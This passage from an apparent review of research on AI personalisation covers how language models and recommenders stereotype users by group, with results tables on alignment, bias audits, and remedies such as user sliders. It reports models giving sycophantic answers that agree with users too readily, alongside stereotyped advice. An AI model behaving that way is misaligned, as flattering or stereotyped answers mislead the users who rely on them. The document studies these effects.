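| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575, 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532, 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539, 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603, 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised alignment in five of the seven models. GPT-5.1's alignment rose from 0.584 to 0.613. For 80.8% of users, however, its answers were closer to the group's centre than the users' own answers were. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models improved by replacing individuals with a group prototype.

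They compare these rates with a human baseline of about 50%. Replacing each person's answers with those of another randomly chosen member of the group would give this rate, because either person is equally likely to be nearer the centre. A rate of 50% is therefore not evidence that a model has understood any individual.

A model could also have a high rate simply because it gives bland answers to everybody. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. In five models, the real labels produced more homogenisation than the shuffled ones for all six ways of grouping people, so the profiles moved these models' answers towards the user's own group.

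A high alignment score is weaker evidence that a model follows the individual than it seems. With no information about the user, GPT-5.1 scored 95% as high as it did with a profile. Most people rate family above politics, so a model can match almost anyone fairly well by knowing which questions tend to get high answers. The published formula also doesn't put four-point and ten-point questions on a common scale, an omission that could raise the correlation further.

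### Why a pull towards the group is not proof of error

If a model is given only a person's group, answering with the group's mean minimises its average squared error. Its answers would then be at or near the centre for everyone, and its homogenisation rate would be close to 100%.

Better information reduces this pull but does not remove it, because a good estimate still gives the group average some weight, as in the weighting formula from the theory section. Take a single question, with answers that follow a normal distribution within the group. Suppose the model makes the best possible use of what it knows, and its guesses have a correlation of r with the true answers of the group's members. The proportion of people whose own answer is further from the group's average than the model's guess is

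½ + arcsin(√((1 − r²) / (1 + 3r²))) / π,

with the angle in radians. This gives 100% when r is 0, about 73% when r is 0.5, and 58% when r is 0.9. With 55 unrelated questions and a correlation of 0.5 on each, the guesses would be nearer the centre for almost everyone. GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% is therefore no higher than a good but poorly informed guesser might produce.

A model that answers poorly can also have a low homogenisation rate, because random answers are usually far from any group's centre. Llama-3.1-8B had by far the lowest rate with profiles, and also the lowest alignment.

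The ratio of the differences between groups in the models' answers to the real differences gives stronger evidence of stereotyping. A model that gave every person their group's true average would have a ratio of 1. With profiles, the ratio was 1.40 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.46 for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.77 for QwQ-32B, so these models exaggerated how much groups differ. GPT-5.1 did not exaggerate the differences, with a ratio of 0.95, although its answers varied only 55% as much within groups as people's did.

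Qwen2.5-7B failed most clearly. Its ratio was also 1.40, and its homogenisation rate was 69.4%. Adding demographic profiles made its guesses about individuals worse, lowering its alignment from 0.599 to 0.550.

None of this helps someone like Ben, because even the best guess from his demographic profile would be wrong about his religion. A better model could not correct that guess without learning something else about him.

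### Conversations in place of profiles

When GPT-5.1 received a conversation instead of a profile, its answers moved away from the group's centre but did not move closer to the individual people. Its homogenisation rate fell to 32.4%, which Zhong and colleagues see as a partial correction of stereotyping. But alignment also fell, to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, both lower than with no information. The career conversations produced less homogenisation than the investment ones (20.7% against 44.1%) but worse alignment.

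The way the researchers produced the conversations may explain this. GPT-5 played each survey respondent, working from that person's profile, and another model replied. In one example, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. GPT-5 could invent personal details for him, but these would not show how much the real respondent trusted elections.

GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate in the career conversations fell sharply only after the third turn. It was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that personal content builds up until it overrides the group prototype. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen2.5-72B's hardly changed. These results show how easily a conversation can shift a model away from the group average, but they do not show that the model learned about the respondent, because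 GPT-5 invented the personal content.

The researchers repeated part of the test with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models gave answers further from the group's centre when given a real conversation than when given a profile. However, this check measured only the distance from the centre, not whether the models' answers matched the participants' own views.

The models' instructions also differed. Without information about the user, the model was told to answer from its "general perspective". With a profile, it was told to tailor its answer to the user's situation, and after a conversation the user told it to "assume you are me". Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that the wording of such instructions can change the result even when the information stays the same. They gave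 four models 101 questions from the same survey and measured how far mentioning a country moved the models' answers towards the answers of that country's people, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance.

In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.007 closer to a country's national results when the prompt said that the user came from there, 0.031 closer when the model had to answer as someone from there, and 0.073 closer when it had to predict such a person's answer. The wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.018 to 0.019). These tests didn't compare the models' answers with those of individuals, but some of the differences between Zhong's conditions may likewise come from the instructions rather than from what the model knew about the user.

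### Whether more information about the person helps

Ben's problem is that the model has information only about his group, so an obvious remedy is to give it more information about him. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with "digital twins", language models that are given one person's data and prompted to answer as that person would. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 questions, including those from 19 personality tests. The researchers then asked the same people, all Americans, and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a particular article.

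The table compares twins with versions of the same model (GPT-4.1) that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale. For each outcome, the correlation across people shows whether the model predicts who will score higher than whom.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
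| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy compared with demographic facts alone, though they did help the model rank people. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. With demographic facts alone, the model might answer 3 for both, and with full information it might answer 3 and 5. The order is now right, but each answer is still off by one point.

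This is also why Zhong's alignment scores, which are calculated across questions for each person, are so much higher than the twins' correlations. A model that gives everyone the same answers can get high alignment scores even though it cannot rank people.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those the model gave when it had only demographic information, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. The comparison is suggestive, but two sets of answers from the same model should resemble each other for many reasons, and people's answers also vary in ways no profile captures. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a service built on them would probably fit those users best.

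In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested how well three models predicted 500 people's answers to 183 questions from a long-running German survey. They steadily increased how much of each person's earlier data the models received. Accuracy and the correlation across people both rose, but the gains shrank as more data was added. The highest correlation was 0.590, three times that of Peng's twins.

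The type of question probably explains much of the difference. The German survey covers matters such as work, family and household equipment, so earlier answers may predict the remaining ones well. Peng and colleagues tested people in new experiments, often on unrelated subjects. An agent with plenty of information about a user's work may therefore still predict poorly how that user wants to hear bad news.

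When the models had all the data, every one of them was more accurate with a person's past questions and answers than with a written summary of that person. A summary may keep the traits that make someone recognisable as a type and leave out the exceptions. Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite an earlier study that gave models two-hour interviews with participants. On a general social survey, these models' accuracy was 0.83 of the participants' own consistency over two weeks, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographic facts.

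Adding information is less useful if the model cannot tell which parts of it bear on the question. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) measured 19 values, such as security and tradition, using a questionnaire. For each request for advice, they scored every value as

s = u × r,

where u is how much the user prioritises the value compared with their own average, and r is its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). The model received only the two values with the highest scores, plus up to two relevant values that mattered less to the user.

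Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad and has a u of 1.2 for self-direction, 0.5 for security and −0.8 for tradition. If the relevance of these three values is 1, 1 and 0.5, their scores are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.4. The prompt would tell the model to give advice that reflects self-direction and security and gives little weight to tradition.

In a test on the value profiles of 152 real people, this method produced answers that matched the profiles better than answers based on demographic facts, the full profile of 19 values, or no information. The comparison with the full profile is important because that profile contained everything the better method used. But "matched" means that the answer expressed the right values, and the prompt had told the model which values to express. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they were not trying to predict users' choices. Their result shows that selecting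 relevant information can make a model follow a person's stated priorities, but not whether the person would find the advice better.

### Labels that help on request and stereotype without one

The same label can be useful in one request and harmful in the next, so a single score for adaptation can combine both effects. BASIS-Bench, a benchmark by Ambilduke and colleagues, scores them separately and permits adaptation to a user's identity only on request. The researchers tested eight models that accept spoken input.

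In the stereotyping test, the model receives a spoken sentence and chooses a continuation. One option fits a stereotype about the speaker's age or gender, one contradicts it, and one is irrelevant. Only the personalisation tests instruct the model to consider who is speaking. For gender, these tests have the model choose between two answers, such as a men's and a women's bicycle saddle. For age, it has to answer in a style meant for a child or an adult.

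The table gives averages across the eight models, first when they had only the speaker's voice and then when they also had a written label, such as "elderly" or "female". In the stereotyping test, 50% means the models made stereotyped and contrary choices equally often. Random guessing would score 50% in the gender personalisation test.

| Test and speaker | Voice only | Voice and label |
|---|---|---|
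| Stereotyped choices, elderly | 50% | 70% |
| Stereotyped choices, young | 47% | 56% |
| Stereotyped choices, women | 57% | 62% |
| Stereotyped choices, men | 42% | 45% |
| Requested tailoring correct, women | 76% | 99% |
| Requested tailoring correct, men | 39% | 94% |
| Requested tailoring correct, children | 70% | 95% |
| Requested tailoring correct, adults | 37% | 62% |

Labels improved personalisation and increased stereotyped choices for every kind of speaker, with the largest increase in stereotyped choices for elderly people. Without labels, Qwen3-Omni's choices appeared balanced because it mostly did not use the age it could detect in a voice, not because it avoided stereotypes. It recognised 88.1% of elderly voices when asked to classify them, but made stereotyped choices for elderly speakers only 53.1% of the time from the voice alone, compared with 85.3% when given the label.

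Results were similar when the models read a transcript instead of hearing the speaker, so most of the stereotyping came from the language model, not its processing of the voice. Without a label, the models favoured the women's version in the personalisation test whoever was speaking, which explains why they did worse than chance for men.

The personalisation scores are weak evidence of how well answers fit individuals. In the gender tests, a model succeeds by choosing the option written for the right gender. The age test is scored on the assumption that adults want an expert, impersonal answer and children want a funny one, so a model could get full marks for giving an adult an expert answer when that person would have preferred a funny one. All the voices were synthetic, and the stereotyping test forced a choice between continuations, which a normal conversation does not. The table still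 shows operators that a label stored to improve answers to a few requests may alter answers to many others.

### What a stored profile does to unrelated answers

Products with memory carry such labels from one conversation to the next. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the labels affect models' answers to questions unrelated to the user. They gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with short scenarios about other people. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he most likely feels joy.

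Human reviewers helped remove nine of the 42 questions because the answers might reasonably depend on who was involved. The models then answered the remaining 33 with no user profile, with profiles of advantaged users (wealthy and well connected), and with profiles of the same people rewritten as disadvantaged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
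|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Average of all 15 models | 73.3% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Fang and colleagues emphasise the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, which was significant in several of the strongest models. On average, though, adding any profile lowered scores by about four points, and a disadvantaged profile lowered them by less than one point more. Qwen2.5 7B even did better with disadvantaged users. The average drop is little more than one question out of 33. Part of it may come from adding any long text to the prompt, which researchers could check by adding an equally long passage about something else.

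A newer study, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of interference. Profiles lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics and general knowledge questions by up to 4.3%. In one example, a widowed former police officer asks what GDP measures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compares it to crime statistics, a comparison that does little harm but does not help him understand GDP.

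The same study measured what personalised advice leaves out. For open questions such as how to earn extra income, the researchers collected the options that models suggested to 50 users and marked which ones would be useful to each user. On average across all 13 models, users received 81% of the options useful to them when the model had no personal information, 55% when it had memories of earlier conversations, 43% when it had a profile and 40% when it had both.

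These losses may look worse than they are. For one example question in the paper, all 13 options counted as useful to each of the five users shown, so the score only measured the number of suggestions, and a short list of well-chosen options would score badly. In the paper's separate statistical analysis of 200 user-question pairs, the estimated loss was much smaller, at 5.5 points for a profile and 2.5 for memory. The researchers also used artificial memories and made sure these did not help with the question. In the Google DeepMind trial, the chatbot remembered real earlier sessions, but this did not make people think it was more competent.

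Which options the models leave out may matter more than how many. On the question about extra income, the models suggested online surveys and other small digital tasks more often to users aged 22 or under, and steered women towards selling crafts. They were less likely to suggest consulting to people in poor physical health, although consulting pays better and many of these people could do it from home. These patterns come from a single question, and the researchers tested many combinations of options and traits, so some may be due to chance.

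The study also looked at sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with users too readily. The researchers took 1,000 questions that had produced a sycophantic answer and repeated them with 20 different users. At least three-quarters of the users got a sycophantic answer on 57.8% of the questions, while a quarter or fewer got one on only 5.5%. As in the test of emotional understanding, having a profile at all seemed to matter more than whose profile it was.

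A model may use a few of a user's stored opinions to guess the rest. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the US, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They never named a party. They entered the opinions either as custom instructions, which the user writes in the settings, or through conversations that ChatGPT saved to its memory. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

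When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border to the user whose custom instructions contained four Republican opinions, none of them about immigration. When asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and local safety initiatives to the same user, and investment in education and climate action to the user with Democratic opinions. These are reasonable guesses about the average voter with such views, but they would be wrong about a Catholic who opposes abortion and wants more immigration. The choice of news stories, by contrast, showed no link to the user's opinions.

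With three accounts and mostly one answer per question, the study cannot separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation between answers. On its measure of shared vocabulary, the Republican user's answers through memory and through custom instructions had slightly less in common (23% of distinct words on average) than the Republican and Democratic users' answers through memory (24%). The two memories were not equivalent either, because ChatGPT saved the Democratic opinions during discussion but kept arguing against the Republican user's views on diversity programmes and vaccination, and saved them only after the researchers told it to. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also invented both users, so there was no real person to say whether the advice about the border was what they wanted to hear.

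## Evidence from recommender systems and assistants in use

Recommender systems choose which films, songs, products or advertisements to show each person. They have adapted to real users for much longer than language models have, and they record how people respond. A recommender can treat someone as a typical member of a group without knowing their sex, age or race, and its own records can then make that treatment look justified.

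### How a recommender confirms its own guess

Many recommenders compare people by what they have watched, bought or clicked on, which often differs between groups. If far more women than men have watched a certain set of films, a recommender that matches users with similar histories will partly sort people by sex, even if it has no record of their sex.

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 people have similar histories, and 60% of them prefer item A while 40% prefer item B. They click on the item they prefer half the time they see it, and on the other item a fifth of the time. The program first shows each item to 100 of these people. On average, A gets 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.2 = 38 clicks and B gets 32, so the program then shows A to all 1,000.

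This time A gets 600 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.2 = 380 clicks, and B gets none because nobody sees it. Over both rounds, A has 418 of the 450 clicks. Its share has risen from 54% to 93%, although nobody's preference has changed. Eighty of the new clicks came from people who prefer B, and their records now suggest that they like A.

A more careful program would divide each item's clicks by the number of times it showed that item. It would get 38% for A again, which is accurate and seems to confirm the choice. But A is still the wrong item for 400 people. If the program showed each person the item they preferred, it would get 500 clicks instead of 380.

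One remedy is to show people something other than the likeliest item now and then. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, explains that some learning algorithms break the loop by adding a controlled amount of informed randomness. In the example, if the program shows B to someone and they click on it, the probability that they prefer B rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 62.5%,

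which is enough to justify switching that person to B. However, this works only if the program keeps the click as evidence about the individual. If it merely adds the click to the group's total, it will learn once more that 32% of people click on B, and will go on showing everyone A. Grundy, the librarian program, had a similar blind spot, since it could correct only the beliefs that had led to a suggestion.

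### Feedback loops and unequal accuracy

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated a feedback loop in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020). They used data from MovieLens, a website where people rate films, and repeatedly added recommended films to users' records before making the next recommendations. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, and users' recorded tastes drifted away from their original ones. The effect was generally stronger for women, who were the smaller group in the data.

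*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that in other simulations, too, feedback loops made popular items more popular and unpopular items less so. The survey also describes a loop that can occur without a recommender, in which users copy the majority and so make it look larger. But real users depend less on recommendations than simulated ones do. They can search for a film, browse or follow a friend's advice, and each of these gives the program some evidence that its recommendations did not produce. The simulations therefore show how a loop can distort a program's records, but not how large the distortion is on any particular service.

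A recommender can also work better for some groups than for others. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) tested this in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* They ran recommenders on two datasets of people's past choices, each from a different field, and measured how useful the results would have been to users of different ages and genders. Accuracy differed between men and women in both datasets and between age groups in one.

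A program has more examples to learn from in a large group, but Ekstrand and colleagues found that the differences between groups only sometimes followed group size. Popularity complicates the comparison, since a test based on past choices tends to reward a program for recommending whatever was already popular. Recommendations for a user with obscure tastes may score poorly partly because the records contain few of the things that user would have liked.

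Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated the work in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* and again found differences by age and gender. The accuracy of recommendations fell steadily with users' age, was lower for women than for men, and was higher for people from countries with many users in the data. How much people used the service and how popular their choices were also predicted accuracy. Both varied between groups, so some of the differences may reflect habits rather than age or gender.

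An overall average can hide such losses. Suppose 900 users get recommendations with an accuracy of 0.30 and 100 users get 0.20, for an average of 0.29. A change to the program raises accuracy to 0.31 for the larger group and lowers it to 0.15 for the smaller one. The average rises to 0.294, so the operator adopts the change, and accuracy for the smaller group falls by a quarter.

### Job advertisements that reach different people

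An advertiser can choose whom to target on Facebook, but the platform then decides which of those people see the advertisement. To isolate the platform's choice, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements for real types of job and targeted the same broad audience with each (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

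An auction can turn a moderate difference in predicted interest into a much larger difference in who sees an advertisement. Suppose an employer offers $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Showing the advertisement is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, the job advertisement goes to every man and no woman.

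Budgets and competing bids can skew who sees an advertisement even when men and women are equally interested in it. If cosmetics shops bid heavily for women's attention, an advertiser with a small budget will mostly reach men. Ali and colleagues found that an advertisement's budget and content each contributed significantly to the skew in who saw it.

They also tested whether the skew depended on users' reactions. They made the pictures in some advertisements so transparent that people could not see them, although software could still detect them. The audiences remained skewed in much the same way. The platform had therefore used the picture itself to predict who would be interested, before anyone could respond to it. Clicks may strengthen such a prediction later.

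These figures describe Facebook's system in 2019 and do not show how many women would have applied for the lumber jobs. But it matters who hears about a vacancy. An employer could have spotted the gender skew in the audience statistics that Facebook gives advertisers, while the women who never saw the advertisement had no way of knowing about the skew.

### Do recommendations change what people like?

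In the example with items A and B, people's tastes stayed the same. But if people come to like what they see often, a recommender could make its guess true. Suppose 5% of the people who still prefer B switch to A after each of ten rounds. About 240 of the original 400 would then still prefer B, and A would be the favourite of 76% of the group. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a more general mathematical model, in which users' preferences move towards the recommendations and programs that rely heavily on their current best guess can polarise those preferences.

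It is hard to tell from a service's records whether its users' tastes have changed or its mix of users has. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users prefer A and 400 prefer B. If half of those who prefer B get bored and leave, the share who prefer A will rise from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. Others who prefer B may stay and click on A because it is all they get. To separate these cases, researchers would have to randomly vary what people see and then measure their preferences outside the service, including those of people who left.

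Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that people may adjust to the way a service treats them. Users came to like a cold, formal chatbot more during the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, and students did better with lessons that matched a false learning-styles result. But Wang and colleagues found that stereotyped image-search errors barely changed people's beliefs. Their experiment was much shorter, however, than the years people may spend using a recommender.

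### What carries over to dialogue

A chatbot can escape the loop by asking users what they want, which most recommenders cannot do. In the example, the question "Would you rather have A or B?" would show which option each user prefers, provided they answer honestly. A chatbot can also give a reason for its suggestion, which the user can dispute, though the audit of university and neighbourhood recommendations showed that the reasons a chatbot gives can be false.

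However, a chatbot's influence is harder to measure than a recommender's. A recommender chooses from a catalogue and can record which items it showed and which it left out. When a chatbot answers a question about careers, there is no list of the careers it could have mentioned. Kantharuban and colleagues could compare neighbourhoods because they asked for lists of them. Most conversations contain nothing so easy to count, and a slightly more discouraging tone is even harder to detect.

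The loop can also reappear in a chatbot with memory. Suppose it advises an autistic user to skip a party, the user agrees, and the program stores "prefers quiet evenings". The next time someone invites the user out, the weighting formula from the theory section would count that note as an observation of the individual and reduce the weight of the group average. But the note came partly from advice based on that average, so it is not independent evidence. After ten such evenings, the program would have a detailed record of the user, but the record might contain very little information about what the user would have chosen without its advice.

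Developers who train models on users' ratings can also miss what users want. Asking people to compare two answers is better than counting clicks on one, because developers can at least see which answer lost. But the same model often writes both answers, and if it leaves an option out of both, no rating can show that the user wanted it.

### Names in real ChatGPT requests

The audits described earlier mostly used requests that researchers had written or assembled. Eloundou and colleagues instead used 1.1 million real English messages that paying ChatGPT users sent between late 2023 and January 2024, each the first in its conversation. They had six OpenAI models answer the messages as if the user had a woman's name or a man's name. They also compared names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans.

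These messages came from a pool of about 11.4 million, which the researchers had used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort by subject. About 30% of the pool fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. GPT-4o also compared the answers, so people did not have to read private conversations. For each pair, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

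Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin, a quarter of all pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore measured the net rate:

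H = P(harmful stereotype) − P(the same stereotype reversed),

averaged over requests. A coin-tossing model scores zero. ChatGPT's answers to the ECE request did vary with the name, but changing "5" projects to "some" projects removed the difference, which shows how little a single request can reveal about a model.

When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to whom, it rated nearly any difference as harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the labels. Hiding the labels solved this. On 50 pairs of answers to public requests, its gender ratings then had a correlation of 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges. The correlations for race were lower: 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The results for gender are therefore more reliable than those for race.

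In a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% on stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes generally got lower ratings than gender stereotypes, though travel was a slight exception. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

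GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions. The standard text that accompanies custom instructions says that the user's profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may be part of the reason. Training had a larger effect. Before the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers, the models' rates on selected tasks were roughly 3 to 12 times as high as after it.

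GPT-4o also rated pairs of answers for differences that were not necessarily harmful. The answer in simpler language was slightly more often the one for the woman's name (a score of 52.1%, where 50% means no difference). Stories for women's names were also slightly more likely to use female pronouns for the main character (52.7%). No user could notice such small differences from their own conversations. GPT-4o's ratings of which answer was simpler agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.48), so the true difference in simplicity may be even smaller.

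The method changes only the name, so it would miss any effect of how women and men write or what they ask about. ChatGPT also had a name for the user in only about 15% of conversations at the time. The researchers generated new answers to old requests, so nobody acted on those answers. The study therefore measures stereotypes in answers to realistic requests, but not their effect on people.

### Newer models

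OpenAI has kept using the name test, and its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), a report on the model's safety, describes a harder version. The user introduces themselves ("Hi, I'm Ashley"), the model greets them by name, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test has more than 600 requests, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI divides the results by ten before publishing them because it considers the requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones.

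| Model | Result on the difficult requests | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.8% | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 1.12% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two models, so the scores show no clear progress across the four. OpenAI also ran this test on the GPT-5.6 models.

The published scores look worse than the 2024 results, even after the division by ten. A score of 1.12% is more than ten times the 0.1% ceiling that Eloundou and colleagues reported for random requests. Either the newer models stereotype users much more in ordinary use, or the difficult requests are over 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to produce a stereotype. The second explanation is more plausible because most ordinary requests leave little room for a stereotype and a greeting makes the name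 more prominent. If so, dividing by ten does not give a realistic estimate of the rate in everyday conversations, and a new random sample of real requests is needed to get one.

The test could also miss new weaknesses in a later model, because its 600 requests target those of GPT-4o mini.

### How a low average can hide a large effect

Eloundou's rate of less than 0.1% may seem hard to reconcile with the audit by Wohn and colleagues, in which disclosing autism completely changed the advice some models gave. Both can be right, because they average over different things. The rate across all requests is

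H = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … ,

where each s is the share of requests of one kind and each h is the rate for that kind. Debugging code and converting units take up a large part of the total and contribute almost nothing to the harm. An audit, by contrast, reports a single h, usually one that the researchers expected to be high.

Suppose 1 in 200 users tells a chatbot that they are autistic, and 1 in 100 of their requests is about whether to accept a social invitation. In the audit, the disclosure made Claude 3.5 Haiku 58.9 percentage points more likely to advise declining. Across all requests from all users, this would come to

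0.005 × 0.01 × 0.589 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. A developer who watched only the overall average would never notice it, although the disclosure would have changed the advice for more than half of the requests in which an autistic user asked about an invitation.

The studies also define an effect differently. The autism audit counted any change in advice, including changes that some autistic people welcomed, whereas Eloundou and colleagues counted only pairs of answers that GPT-4o classified as harmful. They varied only a name, which is a weaker cue than the direct statement Wohn and colleagues used.

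Estimates of political bias also depend on the denominator. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes a test of about 500 requests that used five measures of bias, including whether the model mirrored or amplified the user's stance. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of its answers to real users showed political bias, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. If only 1 in 100 answers were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased, and that rate is more useful to someone who asks about an election.

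### What scale does to a small rate

Even a low rate of harmful stereotyping can affect many people. Suppose an assistant answers a billion requests a day and knows the user's name in 15% of them. At a net rate of 0.1%, the highest rate consistent with the 2024 results for random requests, a name would lead to a harmful stereotype 150,000 times a day. Someone who made ten requests a day to an assistant that knew their name would get about four stereotyped answers a year.

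Whether that matters depends on the content of the answers. Four fairy tales with a helpless princess are a minor nuisance, but one piece of bad career advice may be more serious. The total of 150,000 counts every case equally, so a developer would also need to know how serious each one is.

Human careers advisers have different prejudices, so a student who distrusts one can try another. But an assistant with a slight tendency to suggest nursing to women has that tendency with every woman who uses it. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that biases too subtle for any one user to detect could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate.

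Detecting changes in such low rates takes a lot of data. Suppose one model has a rate of 0.1% and its successor 0.05%, and a researcher scores each pair of answers as harmful or not. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference, the researcher would need about 47,000 pairs from each model. OpenAI can draw them from its own records. Outside researchers have public collections of conversations, but these may not resemble what most people ask. OpenAI has published the text that passes custom instructions to its models, which lets others repeat that part of the method with their own requests. Memory had the higher rates, but others could not reproduce it exactly through OpenAI's public interface.

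## Tests of remedies: user control, disclosure and limits on inference

Counting how often a name or label changes an answer doesn't show how to prevent the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones. An operator could let users set the agent's manner, show them what the system has guessed about them, block the guess inside the model, or have the agent ask before it adapts. Researchers have tested versions of all four, mostly in small or short studies. Each remedy either reduces useful adaptation or requires more effort from the user.

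### Letting users set the agent's manner

An agent doesn't need to infer users' personality if they choose how lively or blunt it is. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a GPT-4.1 chatbot with eight personality sliders. The sliders ran from 1 to 5 and had names such as "decency", "vibrancy", "neuroticism" and "serviceability" (roughly, helpfulness). Participants set all eight before each conversation and could then adjust one slider after each of six exchanges.

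Every participant did three tasks, each calling for a different kind of support. They talked about stress before a deadline in the informational task, discussed a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich in the emotional task, and worked out how to lead a difficult team in the appraisal task.

The researchers found three patterns of adjustment. Steady users barely changed the sliders after the start. Adaptive users experimented, often turning traits up over time, while reactive users moved back and forth, for example by starting high and lowering the settings after seeing the chatbot's replies. In the informational task, 63.3% of people were adaptive, and in the emotional task, 63.3% were reactive. In the appraisal task, 48.3% were steady and 33.3% were adaptive. However, in their discussion the researchers describe most people in the informational task as steady, which contradicts their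 own results, so the differences between tasks are less certain than they appear from the percentages.

People's final settings also varied by task. An agent that saved one setting per user might therefore answer a question about deadlines in the style the user had chosen for discussing a nightmare. But some preferences hardly varied. In every task, engagement, decency and serviceability were among the four traits people most often called relevant, so an operator could build these into the default for everyone.

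The most useful split was in the informational task, where 46.7% of participants ended up with a lively, supportive chatbot and 38.3% with a plain one that scored low on most traits except serviceability. No single default would suit both groups. The study did not measure participants' own personalities, and did not need to, because participants adjusted the chatbot themselves with sliders.

Participants trusted this chatbot more than they had said they trusted automated agents in general (an average of 3.85 against 3.57). This is weak evidence that the sliders increased trust, because nobody used a version with a fixed personality. People may trust any chatbot they have just had a pleasant conversation with more than they trust automated agents in general. Fifteen participants said that moving the sliders made little difference, and seven asked for ready-made personalities to start from.

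Such requests reflect the main drawback of user control, which is the effort it takes. Richards (2026), in *Personalizing LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, writes that letting users configure an assistant reduces the risk of profiling them but takes more work from them than having it infer their needs. In a preliminary test by Richards, 14 novice programmers felt that an assistant which inferred their needs understood their questions better and answered more clearly than an unpersonalised one. If this holds more widely, users who never open the settings would lose these benefits when an operator turns inference off.

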